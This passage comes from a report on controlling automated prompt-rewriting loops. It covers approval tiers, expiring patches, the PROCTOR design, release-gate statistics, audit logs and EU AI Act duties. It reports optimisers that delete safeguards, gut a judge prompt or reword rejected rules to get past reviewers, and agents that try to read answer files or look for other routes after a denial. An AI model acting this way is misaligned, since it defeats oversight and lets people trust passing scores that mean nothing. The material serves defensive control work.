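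Here q is the chance that a change is harmful, r is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful change, and H is the damage it would do before someone reversed it. On the other side, w is the cost of the review, h is the daily loss while the old prompt stays in place, and D is the delay in days.

Suppose r is 40%, close to the catch rate in the experiment on hidden defects. A change to the greeting has a 2% chance of doing $200 of damage, so review saves $1.60 on average, less than the manager earns in five minutes. A new refund rule has a 10% chance of doing $10,000 of damage, so review saves $400 on average. If the review costs $50 and keeping the old prompt costs $200 a day, approval is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.75 days. With a two-week queue, the shop would do better to release the rule without review. These numbers are invented, and H is hard to price when the harm is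 a leaked address, but the example shows that whether to require approval depends on the kind of change and how quickly the shop can review it.

### Approval by consequence

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting an agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The system blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The shop can sort changes to its assistant in a similar way.

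| Change | Example | Who approves | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A shorter greeting | Nobody beforehand; the manager reads a few each month | Old and new text |
| Refund rule | Refund cracked items without a photograph | The manager, within one working day | The text, and 20 conversations under each prompt |
| Tool permission | The assistant may change a delivery address | The manager and whoever is responsible for customer data | The worst action the tool allows, its limits, and a trial on a copy |
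| Judge | Higher marks for solving a problem in one reply | Someone who doesn't run the optimiser | Old and new scores for the same conversations |
| Emergency patch | Claims that mention a staff promise go to a person | The employee on call, at once; the manager within 72 hours | The attack, and the number of customers affected |

The wording tier is the riskiest to get wrong, because an edit such as "Aim to settle every query in a single reply" looks like wording but could change how queries are handled. The shop should therefore sort edits by fixed features. An edit counts as a rule if it touches money, identity checks, customer data, tools or the handover to staff, deletes an instruction, or adds "always" or "never". A person should decide doubtful cases. A language model could help with the sorting, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*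 (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some risky actions when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

The manager reviewing a refund rule should see conversations with honest customers as well as fraudsters. The shop also needs a list of rejected rules, with the reasons. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another route after a person denies a request. An optimiser seeking a higher score could likewise keep rewording a rejected rule until a tired reviewer accepts it.

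Granting a tool permission needs stricter approval than changing a written rule, because it expands what the assistant can do if every written instruction fails. For example, a thief who persuades the assistant to change a delivery address gets the parcel, and restoring the old prompt won't bring it back. Reviewers should establish the worst the tool could do, which doesn't require predicting how the assistant will behave.

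A change to the judge doesn't affect customers immediately, but it influences every prompt the optimiser selects afterwards. The person who runs the optimiser has a reason to prefer a judge that makes the results look good, so someone else should approve the change. The shop shouldn't release a new judge and a new prompt together, because nobody could then tell which one had changed the score. Criteria drift will make legitimate changes to the judge fairly common, so the approval process has to be quick enough for people to use.

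The tiers make the workload manageable. A full review takes 85 minutes per change, five for the text and 80 for the conversations, so the manager would need about 28 hours a week to review 20 changes. If only two of the 20 are refund rules, those take just under three hours, which leaves about an hour for results in use and a sample of the wording changes. There is little direct evidence that such tiers catch more mistakes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no commercial agent that adjusts its requests to the risk of each action, although researchers have proposed it. The shop should therefore keep planting bad changes in every tier, including the one nobody reads beforehand.

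### Patches that expire

Some weaknesses need to be patched immediately. If customers are sharing a successful refund trick on a Saturday, the employee on call should be able to release a patch at once, or let software release it. The patch may only restrict the assistant, not approve refunds, add a tool or change the judge, so the worst it can do is inconvenience honest customers for a limited time.

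A 72-hour limit covers a weekend. Removing an unapproved patch after that would reopen the weakness, while keeping it would let a temporary rule become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent pause when nobody answers a request. For the shop, this means that once the patch expires, the assistant stops handling any refund claim that mentions a promise by staff, and a person handles those claims until the manager decides. The patch in this example already sends those claims to a person, so the expiry mainly forces a decision. Expiry matters more for a patch that refuses the claims outright.

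With expiry, the lock-picking rule that Slater's filter wrote for itself would have turned away locked-out tenants for three days instead of indefinitely. But that system wrote about 240 rules in each trial, and no manager could judge so many separately before they expired. The shop would have to group patches by the weakness they address and approve each group together. It should also cap the share of conversations that unapproved patches can affect, say at 2%, and call the manager when they reach the cap. The cap would also limit the harm an attacker could do by provoking patches on purpose.

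## Which automatic checks and limits on authority hold up?

A 72-hour limit on emergency patches works only if software enforces it when the manager forgets. The same applies to any rule about who may change the assistant. Wahi's optimisers deleted tax rules and promoted a judge with no marking criteria. In response, Wahi built PROCTOR, a system in which no language model can both write a change and put it into use.

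### How an edit gets through PROCTOR

PROCTOR divides the work among four components. The Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher are language models that can only receive and return text. The Orchestrator is the only component that can run tests, open files and edit the prompt. An edit goes through these steps:

1. The Orchestrator runs the current prompt on the training cases and collects the failures.
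2. The Critic diagnoses what went wrong. It may not suggest wording, because a model that already has an edit in mind might invent a diagnosis to justify it.
3. The Optimizer uses the diagnosis to draft a small edit.
4. The Orchestrator runs mechanical checks on the draft, which are fixed rules that involve no model's judgment.
5. The Teacher grades the draft against written criteria, such as whether it would help with new cases.
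6. The Orchestrator applies the edit, reruns the cases, and keeps the edit if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

After a rejection, the Optimizer can revise its draft up to three times. If none of the revisions works, the Orchestrator restores the last prompt that did. An edit stays only if

$$M(p)=1,\qquad T(p)=1,\qquad R(S\oplus p)\ge R(S)$$

Here S is the current prompt, p is the edit, and S⊕p is the edited prompt. M is 1 if the edit passes the mechanical checks, T is 1 if the Teacher approves, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. If M is 0, the edit fails even if the Teacher approves. For example, a text-matching rule would reject a draft with an instruction for the shop's assistant to run a command, even if the draft included a good explanation of why the command was useful.

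The "≥" means that an edit stays even if it doesn't change the pass rate. Deleting a spare safeguard often has no measurable effect, and none of the mechanical checks tests specifically for deleted safety rules. At the shop, the Teacher would be the main obstacle to such a deletion.

The separation also restricts only the three language models. The Orchestrator holds every permission, so a fault in it could bypass all the other limits.

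### Five layers of protection

PROCTOR's first layer is an isolated test environment, which contains no old results and gives the agent no tools, so the agent can't look up the answers. In four cases, the agent's prompt still told it to read a reference file, and it kept trying until it ran out of time. The Optimizer added an instruction lower in the prompt telling the agent not to try, which fixed two cases. Moving the instruction to the top and stating that it took priority fixed the other two. Removing file access works regardless of the prompt's wording, but an instruction's effect can depend on where it is in the prompt.

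In the second layer, the three language models have no tools or memory, except that the Optimizer retains the objections to its earlier drafts while it is revising. Each model starts afresh in every round and sees only what the Orchestrator sends it. Everything the system has learned is in the prompt and a scorecard, both of which a person can read.

The third layer limits edits. A draft may add one worked example and change two instructions, or five if the Critic finds that the prompt needs restructuring. The mechanical checks also reject text that tells the agent to read files, run commands or contact outside services, and any edit that breaks the required output format. In a later paper, Wahi points out that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that a limit on each round doesn't cap the total change over many rounds. The shop could also limit the total change since a person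 last read the whole prompt.

Some restrictions require the Teacher's judgment. Suppose the Optimizer adds the rule "pass refunds over $400 to staff". The rule is sound if the shop's policy contains that limit, but overfitted if the Optimizer chose $400 only because three failed test cases happened to exceed it. The wording is the same either way, so the Teacher has to consider where the number came from.

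The fourth layer is a holdout set. The Orchestrator splits the cases once, never changes the split, and reads only the overall pass rate on the holdout cases. But Wahi skips this step for suites with fewer than 20 cases, and seven of the ten suites are that small. Where a holdout set exists, a worse result on it only raises a warning. Whether an edit is kept depends on R, which is calculated from the same cases that the Critic and the Optimizer use.

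The last layer is a set of planted cases that no honest system can pass. The shop could include a question about the size of a saucepan whose answer key requires a code that appears nowhere in the question. An assistant that replies with the code has probably seen the key. This could expose a leak nobody had thought of, because the test works however the answers got out. Wahi acknowledges that a pass is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating, and that a system that cheats selectively could avoid the planted case. The shop should leave planted cases out of its ordinary quality score. Planted cases would not catch an optimiser that gets high scores from the judge by using stock phrases, since that requires no access to the answers.

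### What the 13 interventions show

Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversions in about 50 rounds:

| Reason | Count | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 | One suite dropped from 88.9% to 33.3% |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 | |
| Too many worked examples | 2 | The Optimizer's own instructions allowed three; the check allowed one |
| Placeholder replaced the judge's criteria | 1 | Elsewhere, the report credits a human audit |
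| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 | The case was an authoring mistake, found before Wahi isolated the tests |

The total overstates what the finished system did. If the gate promoted the gutted judge prompt, that case can't count as a success for the gate. The impossible case helped expose cheating, but only by accident, and it gave Wahi the idea for the fifth layer. The two rejections for too many examples came from a mismatch between two sets of rules. A team that copies the design should keep its limits in one file that both the Optimizer and the checks use.

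That leaves nine interventions, and the six reversions are the most informative. The Teacher had approved all six edits, but results fell after each one, so the Teacher's approval is no substitute for rerunning the tests. Some of the six drops may have been due to chance, because rerunning an unchanged suite often moved the result by one case and the rule reverses an edit after any drop. The fall from 88.9% to 33.3% is too large for that explanation, since it matches a drop from eight cases to three in the nine-case suite.

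Wahi didn't run the same optimiser without the layers, or remove one layer at a time, so the record can't show which of them are necessary. In the one run on 100 cases that Wahi describes in detail, none of them intervened. Nor does the record show how many harmful edits passed every check. Wahi leaves several risks open:

- The Teacher is itself a language model, grading text that another model wrote to win its approval.
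- An edit that passes on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better suited to this Teacher.
- The scan for forbidden instructions catches only the phrasings on its list.
- Three of the eleven failures have no mechanical remedy, including a judge that treats a typing error as worse than an illegal contract term.

*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) offers a controlled comparison on a related question, whether a check needs the power to block. It tested different checks on the same 599 replies from AI tutors, which can spoil an exercise by giving too much away. A check that only logged problems left the outcome unchanged, as one would expect. When the check could replace a reply with a prepared alternative, the number of replies judged to be failures by at least two of three models fell from 181 to 11. But it replaced 503 of the 599 replies,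 and ratings of helpfulness fell. So a check needs authority to have an effect, but an overly strict one can achieve most of its benefit by blocking nearly everything. The equivalent at the shop would be an assistant that passes most customers to staff.

### How a bad prompt passes a good test

Suppose the shop's release gate tests each new prompt on n randomly chosen conversations and accepts it only if it makes no serious mistakes. If a prompt fails in a share p of all such conversations, the chance that it passes is

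$$(1-p)^n$$

A prompt with a failure rate of 1% has about a 0.05 chance of passing all 300 cases. If a prompt does pass them all, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A failure rate of 1% would still mean three bad conversations a day at the shop.

The loop may also try several prompts. This table assumes that every candidate fails 1% of the time and that the tests are independent:

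| Cases per test | Chance that one candidate passes | Chance that at least one of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% |
| 460 | 1% | 5% |

A test of 100 cases therefore rejects most of these prompts, but a loop that keeps trying will probably get one through by the fifth attempt. The manager's report would show that the new prompt passed all 100 cases.

Reusing the same cases also lets the Optimizer tailor its drafts to them. If it learns which cases its last draft failed, it can write a rule for those and pass without improving elsewhere. Even an overall score reveals something about the cases if the loop uses it many times to decide what to keep. Fresh cases prevent this, but a candidate can still pass by luck. The 90% figure already assumes a fresh, independent test for each candidate, so the shop also has to limit the number of attempts or use more cases.

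A practical arrangement is to let the loop retry without limit on a development set and send only its best prompt to the release gate. If that prompt fails, the cases used to test it join the development set, and the next candidate is tested on new ones. The shop should choose the number of gate cases based on how many candidates it will allow. For five candidates, it needs about 460 cases each to keep the overall chance of accepting a prompt this bad near 5%.

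Those cases take a lot of time to check and cost money to run. At two minutes per conversation, checking 460 would take a person about 15 hours, which is nearly four weeks of the manager's review time. In the 100-case run, the tests used about 45 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), while the diagnosis, drafting and grading used about 15,000. The shop could reserve full human marking for the riskiest changes and use the payment log to mark refund tests automatically.

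The 1% bound also assumes that the judge catches every mistake and that future customers resemble those in the sample, and either assumption may be wrong. If the judge catches only 80% of mistakes, a clean result on 300 cases limits the failure rate to about 1.25%. The second assumption matters more. A fraudster chooses messages deliberately, so 300 clean conversations with ordinary customers reveal little about how the prompt handles an attack.

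### Stricter rules for keeping a change

Luck also affects the steps before the release gate, because most optimisers keep any prompt that raises the score. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested this rule on small Qwen models doing school maths, using the same 40 questions to judge every change. In runs where no large improvement was available, the optimiser accepted 13 to 21 changes. A separate check on 120 questions showed that 72% to 100% of the accepted changes hadn't helped, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

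PACE replaces the habit with a betting rule. The program runs the old and new prompts on the same questions and ignores any question on which they do equally well. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time the new prompt does better, and halves it each time the new prompt does worse. It accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since

$$1.5^8\approx 25.6$$

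One loss raises the requirement to ten wins. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, no matter when the program stops. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tries 100 such prompts could still accept about five.

The number of cases a new prompt breaks also matters. Suppose a new prompt repairs five of the shop's test conversations and breaks three. The average goes up, but this could be chance, since eight coin tosses would produce five or more heads 36% of the time. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit only if its repairs clearly outnumber its breakages and the breakages stay under a cap. When the optimiser instead accepted any edit that raised the average, the edits it kept broke up to 42.8% of the cases the agent had previously solved. The stricter rule cut the 42.8% to zero in the same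 setting and produced the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and task.

Hu and Tang (2026) found less benefit in a preregistered study, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. None of the acceptance rules they tested did better over a whole run than the simple rule of keeping any improvement. This may be because strict rules also reject small but real gains. In one of ZayxShawn's tests, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18.

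Scores were more reliable when more test cases were used to choose prompts. With 16 cases, Hu and Tang's final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new cases. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The shop should therefore not expect a stricter rule to produce a better assistant, but a stricter rule is still worth using because every pointless change takes up review time and risks losing something that no test covers.

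### Safety tests that no average can outweigh

Some failures should block a release however much the new prompt improves everything else. The shop could test each new prompt on a fixed set of messages: requests for other people's addresses, known refund tricks, and valid claims that the assistant must not refuse. Each message needs several runs because the model can answer it differently each time. If the assistant gives out an address 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the failure, but the chance that 30 runs all miss it is only 4%.

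So and colleagues compared acceptance rules in the simulated apps where an agent might use another person's login. They ran six loops under each rule, then gave the resulting prompts to a weaker model.

| An edit stays if | Loops that lost protection | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| the score rises | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| the score rises, with no new misuse in about four risky tasks | 1 of 6 | 40% |
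| the score rises, with almost no misuse and none new in 120 risky runs | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| the score rises, and the agent stays safe with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| the gain is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

With the original model, none of the loops that used the large safety test ended up with an unsafe prompt. But the test could not detect the loss of spare safeguards, some of which mattered when the model changed. The significance rule performed best here, but only because these safeguards barely slowed the agent.

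The weaker model, Qwen3-30B, completed only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, so few companies would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, prompts from the looser rules caused only 2.5 percentage points more misuse than those from the significance rule. The result is still a good reason to rerun every safety test when a supplier changes the model.

The payment system should also refuse any refund above a set amount, because no rewritten instruction can raise that limit.

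### Staged release and rollback

The shop can release a prompt that passes every test to a few customers first, which limits the harm from any remaining fault but takes longer to reveal it. If the prompt handles 5% of the shop's 300 daily conversations, it will reach 15 customers a day. A fault that affects 2% of conversations then has a 26% chance of appearing on the first day and an 88% chance of appearing within a week. With half the conversations, the chance on the first day rises to 95%, but the fault will affect about three customers that day. For a new refund rule, the shop might spend a week at 5% before increasing the share.

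Before that stage, the shop could run a silent trial in which the assistant uses the new prompt to draft replies to real messages without sending them. The manager can then compare how both prompts handle the same messages. The trial has to block the assistant's tools, and it can't show how customers would have reacted.

People's reactions to a change matter because releasing it can alter the conditions under which it is later judged, as *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out. If a new prompt approves refunds too easily, word may spread and bring in more doubtful claims. A week-long trial at 5% release would then underestimate the problem at full release.

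The shop should choose its alarms before the release, when nobody is yet defending the new prompt. For example, it might stop the trial automatically if refunds per 100 conversations reach twice their usual level. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the run continue, so an alarm for serious harm should pause the release before staff discuss it. The threshold must allow for repeated checking, which creates more chances for a false alarm, and for small numbers. With 15 conversations a day, two chance refunds could double the refund rate.

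When the alarm sounds, software can restore the old prompt in seconds, provided that someone has kept everything it depended on, including the model version, the tool permissions and the returns guide it refers to. If the model has changed, nobody has tested the old prompt with it. Rolling back also removes any fixes made since, so a rollback on Friday may reopen a weakness that the shop closed on Wednesday. The shop should rerun its safety tests on the restored version.

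A rollback doesn't recover lost money or parcels, or cancel what the assistant has told people. A customer promised a refund on Tuesday will still expect it. Actions that nobody can reverse therefore need a check before they happen. For example, the shop could hold unusually large refunds for a day, so the alarm has time to work before the money leaves the account.

### The Grok edit of May 2025

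All these gates work only if every change has to pass through them. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's review. According to the company's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

Users noticed because Grok raised the topic in answer to unrelated questions. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem lasted a few hours, and that xAI didn't explain how the person had such access or why the change initially went unnoticed. It was the second such case that year. Engadget reports that in February Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and Trump spread misinformation, and that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit.

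An optimiser with the same access could make such an edit on any night. Requiring approval for changes does little if an account can change the live prompt without it. At the shop, the optimiser's account should only be able to save drafts. The live assistant should load only a version with the manager's recorded approval, and the manager's account shouldn't be able to change the text after approving it. Someone will still need emergency access, and using it should immediately alert a second person.

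Besides stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review every change.

xAI kept its promise to publish Grok's system prompts, at least for a time, but incompletely. In July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI partly blamed a line in its system prompt. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, could not find that line in the published history and called xAI's manual publishing process "clearly not adequate for the job". Days later, as Willison (2025) recorded, xAI published the changes it had made to fix two other problems with Grok. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts.

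However, later evidence suggests that xAI had stopped publishing its prompts regularly. In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the prompts of its chat products. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry written about a year after xAI created its collection, shows no update in the previous six months. The directory could be wrong, or xAI may not have changed its prompts during that time.

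No public evidence shows whether employees can still bypass review. None of these sources reports another unauthorised edit after May 2025, but outsiders would learn of one only if it caused visible trouble or xAI disclosed it. xAI's promise of monitoring is almost as hard to check. The company said in July that it had spotted the two problems, investigated them immediately and was "actively monitoring". Whatever monitoring it had did not prevent the antisemitic posts.

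Even a perfectly enforced review would not have stopped every bad change, because access rights can ensure that the right person approves a change but not that the change is good. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that in July xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, two days after Musk announced an improved Grok. That edit appeared in the public prompts and seems to have had the company's approval.

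## What records does an audit need, and what do laws and standards require?

Suppose a customer complains to the shop in January. On 12 November, its assistant refused to refund her cracked $35 casserole dish because she had no photograph, but that afternoon it refunded a friend who had the same dish and no photograph. The shop asks an auditor who doesn't work on the loop to find out why. The optimiser has replaced the prompt several times since November, so the auditor can't explain the two decisions from the current prompt.

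An auditor needs records that show which prompt was live in each conversation, which version it replaced, and what data and scores led to its selection. The records also need to include the versions of the model and the judge, since both affected the outcome, and the candidates that the optimisation loop rejected. They need to name whoever approved the winning prompt or, if software approved it, include the rule that allowed this.

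### One complete record

An invented record for the shop might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Prompt 42, with its full text; replaced prompt 41 |
| Time in use | 5% of conversations from 10 November 2026, 09:10; all conversations from 17 November, 09:30; replaced by prompt 43 on 1 December, 14:05 |
| Change | Deleted: "Ask for a photograph of any damage." Added: "Ask for a photograph of the damage if the item cost $40 or more." |
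| Reason | In October, 31 valid claims stalled because the customer had no photograph |
| Source data | 120 conversations from October, stored separately, without test traffic |
| Optimiser | Program version; rewriting model and its version; objective "correct refund decisions", version 6 |
| Assistant | Model and its version; returns guide 12; tools for looking up orders and paying refunds of up to $200 |
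| Judge | Model and its version; judge prompt 9 |
| Development scores | 200 cases: prompt 41 got 171 right, prompt 42 got 183 (15 repaired, 3 broken) |
| Release gate | Second of five permitted candidates; no serious mistakes in 460 new cases |
| Rejected candidates | One dropped photographs altogether and failed the gate; one deleted the login check and an automatic rule blocked it; texts and scores attached |
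| Approval | Shop manager, 9 November, 16:20, after reading 20 conversations under each prompt |
| Way back | Prompt 41 with the same model, tools and guide, retested on 9 November |
| Results in use | Refunds per 100 conversations: 4.1 before, 4.6 after; alarm at 8.2 |

This record explains the complaint. On 12 November, prompt 42 was handling only 5% of conversations. The friend got prompt 42, while the customer got prompt 41, which required a photograph. The shop couldn't have worked this out from the date alone, so it also has to store the prompt's version number with every conversation.

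The rejected candidates affect how strong the test result is as evidence. Prompt 42 was the second to reach the gate, so its clean result is fairly strong evidence. It would be much weaker if the loop had already tried 40 candidates at the gate, but a record of the winner alone would not show the difference.

Storing all this takes little space. Wahi's 100-case run used about 45 million tokens, which would be roughly 180 megabytes as plain text. The shop should keep the assistant's original replies as well as the test questions, because a supplier may withdraw the old model before the audit. But the record should refer to successful attacks only by number, leaving their text in the restricted store.

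### Showing that nobody changed the record

Someone at the shop may later want to alter a record, for example to backdate an approval. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it lets an outsider detect it. It relies on a hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a text. Changing one letter of the text produces a different code, and with a good formula nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same code. The log computes each record's code from the record and the code before it:

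$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

Here r_i is record i, h_i is its code, H is the formula, and the two bars mean joining two pieces of text. If someone edits record 42, its code and every later code no longer match.

A person who controls the whole log could recompute every code from record 42 onwards. To prevent this, the shop can send the latest code to an outsider, such as its accountant, each evening. A rewritten log then won't match the accountant's copy, so only the current day's records can be changed without detection.

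The log can still contain a false entry or omit a change. Willison found such an omission when he looked for a line of Grok's prompt in xAI's published history. The shop can detect omissions by having the server that runs the assistant report the hash of the prompt it loads for each conversation. A hash that matches no record means an unrecorded prompt was live. The optimiser should have no access to these reports, for the same reason that an attack generator shouldn't be able to edit its own transcripts.

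### Customers' data in the record

The 120 conversations behind prompt 42 contain names, addresses and perhaps the reason for a bereaved customer's late return. An auditor would like the shop to keep these conversations indefinitely, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long a company may keep personal data and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, leaves those rules in place. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also states that it doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from two specific provisions.

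A chain of hashes makes the conflict worse, because deleting a conversation from it would break every later hash. The usual solution is to store the conversation outside the chain and put only its hash in the record. The shop can then delete the text and still show that 120 conversations existed and that nobody replaced them. A plain hash of something short, such as a phone number, is easy to reverse by trying every number, so the program should add a random secret before hashing and delete that secret along with the text.

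After the deletion, the auditor can no longer repeat the optimisation run. The shop can reduce the loss by keeping a count of each kind of case and an invented conversation that shows the same problem. It should also search the prompts, since optimisers sometimes copy worked examples into them. If prompt 42 included a real customer's story, deleting the log would leave that story in the live assistant. Even if the shop then removed the story, a later rollback could restore it.

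### The auditor's own test cases

A complete record can show that the shop followed its procedure, but not that its tests were good. The loop's developers chose the cases, the judge and the pass mark, and they may all have overlooked the same kind of customer. An auditor who reruns the same 460 cases will probably get the same result, which wouldn't reveal such an omission.

Suppose the auditor writes 100 new conversations and finds serious mistakes in eight. If the true rate on such cases were 1%, eight or more would turn up only about once in 100,000 audits, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The auditor can then have the shop's judge score the same replies. If the judge passes the eight failures, the manager needs to fix the judge, but if it fails them too, the shop's test set lacked cases of this kind and the manager needs to add some.

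The auditor should run these cases on a copy of the live system, after checking that the copy uses the same prompt, model and tools, and should keep the cases away from the optimiser. The auditor should also choose which records to examine, because a company that selects its own sample can leave out unfavourable records.

Independence can conflict with privacy too. The amended AI Act allows a company, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to check a system for bias, if synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be enough. One condition is that no other party may access the data. The shop therefore couldn't simply give the data to an outside auditor. Instead, the auditor might have to send tests to the shop and receive totals back.

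### How 243 software projects documented their prompts

Few teams seem to keep anything close to the sample record. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public code repositories. It selected projects with at least 50 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity), ten contributors and six months of active development, and followed their prompts up to August 2024.

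When programmers save a change, they normally write a short description called a commit message. Of the 931 commit messages for the prompt changes, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those contained only a general phrase such as "Update prompts". Only 62 messages, under 7% of the total, gave any detail about what had changed or why.

The 21.9% is therefore a share of messages, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of prompt changes. A language model picked out the 204 messages and may have missed some. Developers may also have explained a change elsewhere, such as in a discussion thread. The code repository keeps every old version, so an auditor could usually recover the text as it stood on a given date. The missing information is mostly the reason for the change and the evidence that it worked.

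Evidence that a change worked was even harder to find. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to rerun the prompts from 101 projects with documented changes to see whether each change had the intended effect, but only seven projects had the test cases or sample inputs needed to do this. Many of the others had no tests for the parts that use a language model, or built their prompts from data that existed only while the program was running.

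The researchers also reviewed 205 changes that a language model had flagged as possibly making a prompt contradict itself, and confirmed 15. In one, a developer reduced the chunks in which code should be written from 400 lines to 150, but left a later line asking for the next 400. The researchers read only the flagged changes, so they may have missed other contradictions.

These figures come from public projects in which people maintained the prompts, so they provide little evidence about optimisers or private companies. They do weaken one objection to automation, because developers evidently often don't record these details, whereas an optimiser can save every field in the sample record. But software can't supply an honest reason for choosing the objective, so someone at the shop still has to write that down.

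### When a new prompt makes a new system under EU law

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. These include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and education, and safety components in products such as medical devices. The refund assistant isn't one of them, but the shop could create a high-risk system with the same pipeline. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a company that sends a general chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, legally responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, because it has changed the system's purpose, even though the model is unchanged.

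The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) says these dates are fixed and advises companies not to count on another extension. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool released before December 2027 might therefore stay outside the rules for years, until an optimiser changes its design significantly.

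Once the duties apply, the main question for a loop that rewrites prompts is whether an edit counts as a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or change the purpose for which the system was assessed.

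Suppose the shop's hiring tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and the optimiser adds "Prefer applicants without gaps in employment". This could put parents who have taken time off at a disadvantage. CERRE proposes that regulators consider whether a change significantly affects bias, accuracy or robustness, or adds functions that create new risks. It lists revised system prompts that "unlock new capabilities" among the changes that can alter a system's risk. The edit about employment gaps could easily meet the test on bias, but an instruction to write shorter explanations probably wouldn't. If the shop also used the tool to choose staff for promotion, that would probably be a new purpose.

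These are proposals, not official criteria. In June 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises parts of the Act, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. But the Act already defines substantial modification relative to the system as initially assessed, so a series of small edits could add up to one.

After a substantial modification, the law treats an AI system as new and requires a new conformity assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company needn't repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect. For a hiring tool, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Among the listed uses, the European Parliament and Council mention outside assessors only for biometric systems. The law could therefore require the shop to reassess its rewritten hiring prompt but not require an outsider to read it.

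Article 25 determines who has this duty. If the shop buys a finished hiring tool and the shop's optimiser substantially modifies it, the shop replaces the seller as the provider. The amended Article 25 requires the seller to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But a seller that has clearly ruled out high-risk use of its system doesn't have to give this help if a customer turns it into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with any company whose tools or services it uses in the system, which could include the supplier of a prompt optimiser. Free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models are not.

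### Logs, oversight and feedback loops

The European Parliament and Council left the AI Act's articles on logs, human oversight and feedback loops unchanged. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks or a substantial modification. It doesn't mention prompts, but a modification made by changing a prompt would be very hard to identify from a log without prompt versions. The provider's technical documentation must also describe relevant changes over the system's life. The Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs for at least six months and the documentation for ten years. It doesn't expressly require them to keep rejected candidates, which an auditor needs to interpret the winning candidate's score.

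Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Such oversight is different from approving changes, so a closed loop could in principle satisfy Article 14 without anyone reading a new prompt before release, as long as a person can monitor and override the system's decisions. This would be hard in practice if the prompt changed every night, because the overseer's understanding of the system might be out of date.

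Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. In the shop's case, managers might interview only the applicants the tool ranks highly, then give the optimiser a list of successful hires as examples of good candidates. Applicants the tool wrongly ranked low would never appear on that list, so the optimiser would carry the mistake into the next prompt.

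The amended Act gives the AI Office power to order some companies to retain data and documents, and to appoint independent auditors to help monitor compliance. These powers cover most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. They would usually cover a model company's own chatbot, but a national authority would supervise the shop, because it rents its model from someone else.

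### Does a rewriting loop "continue to learn"?

The meaning of "learn" determines whether Article 15's duty on feedback loops and an exception in Article 43(4) apply to automatic prompt rewriting. Under the exception, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

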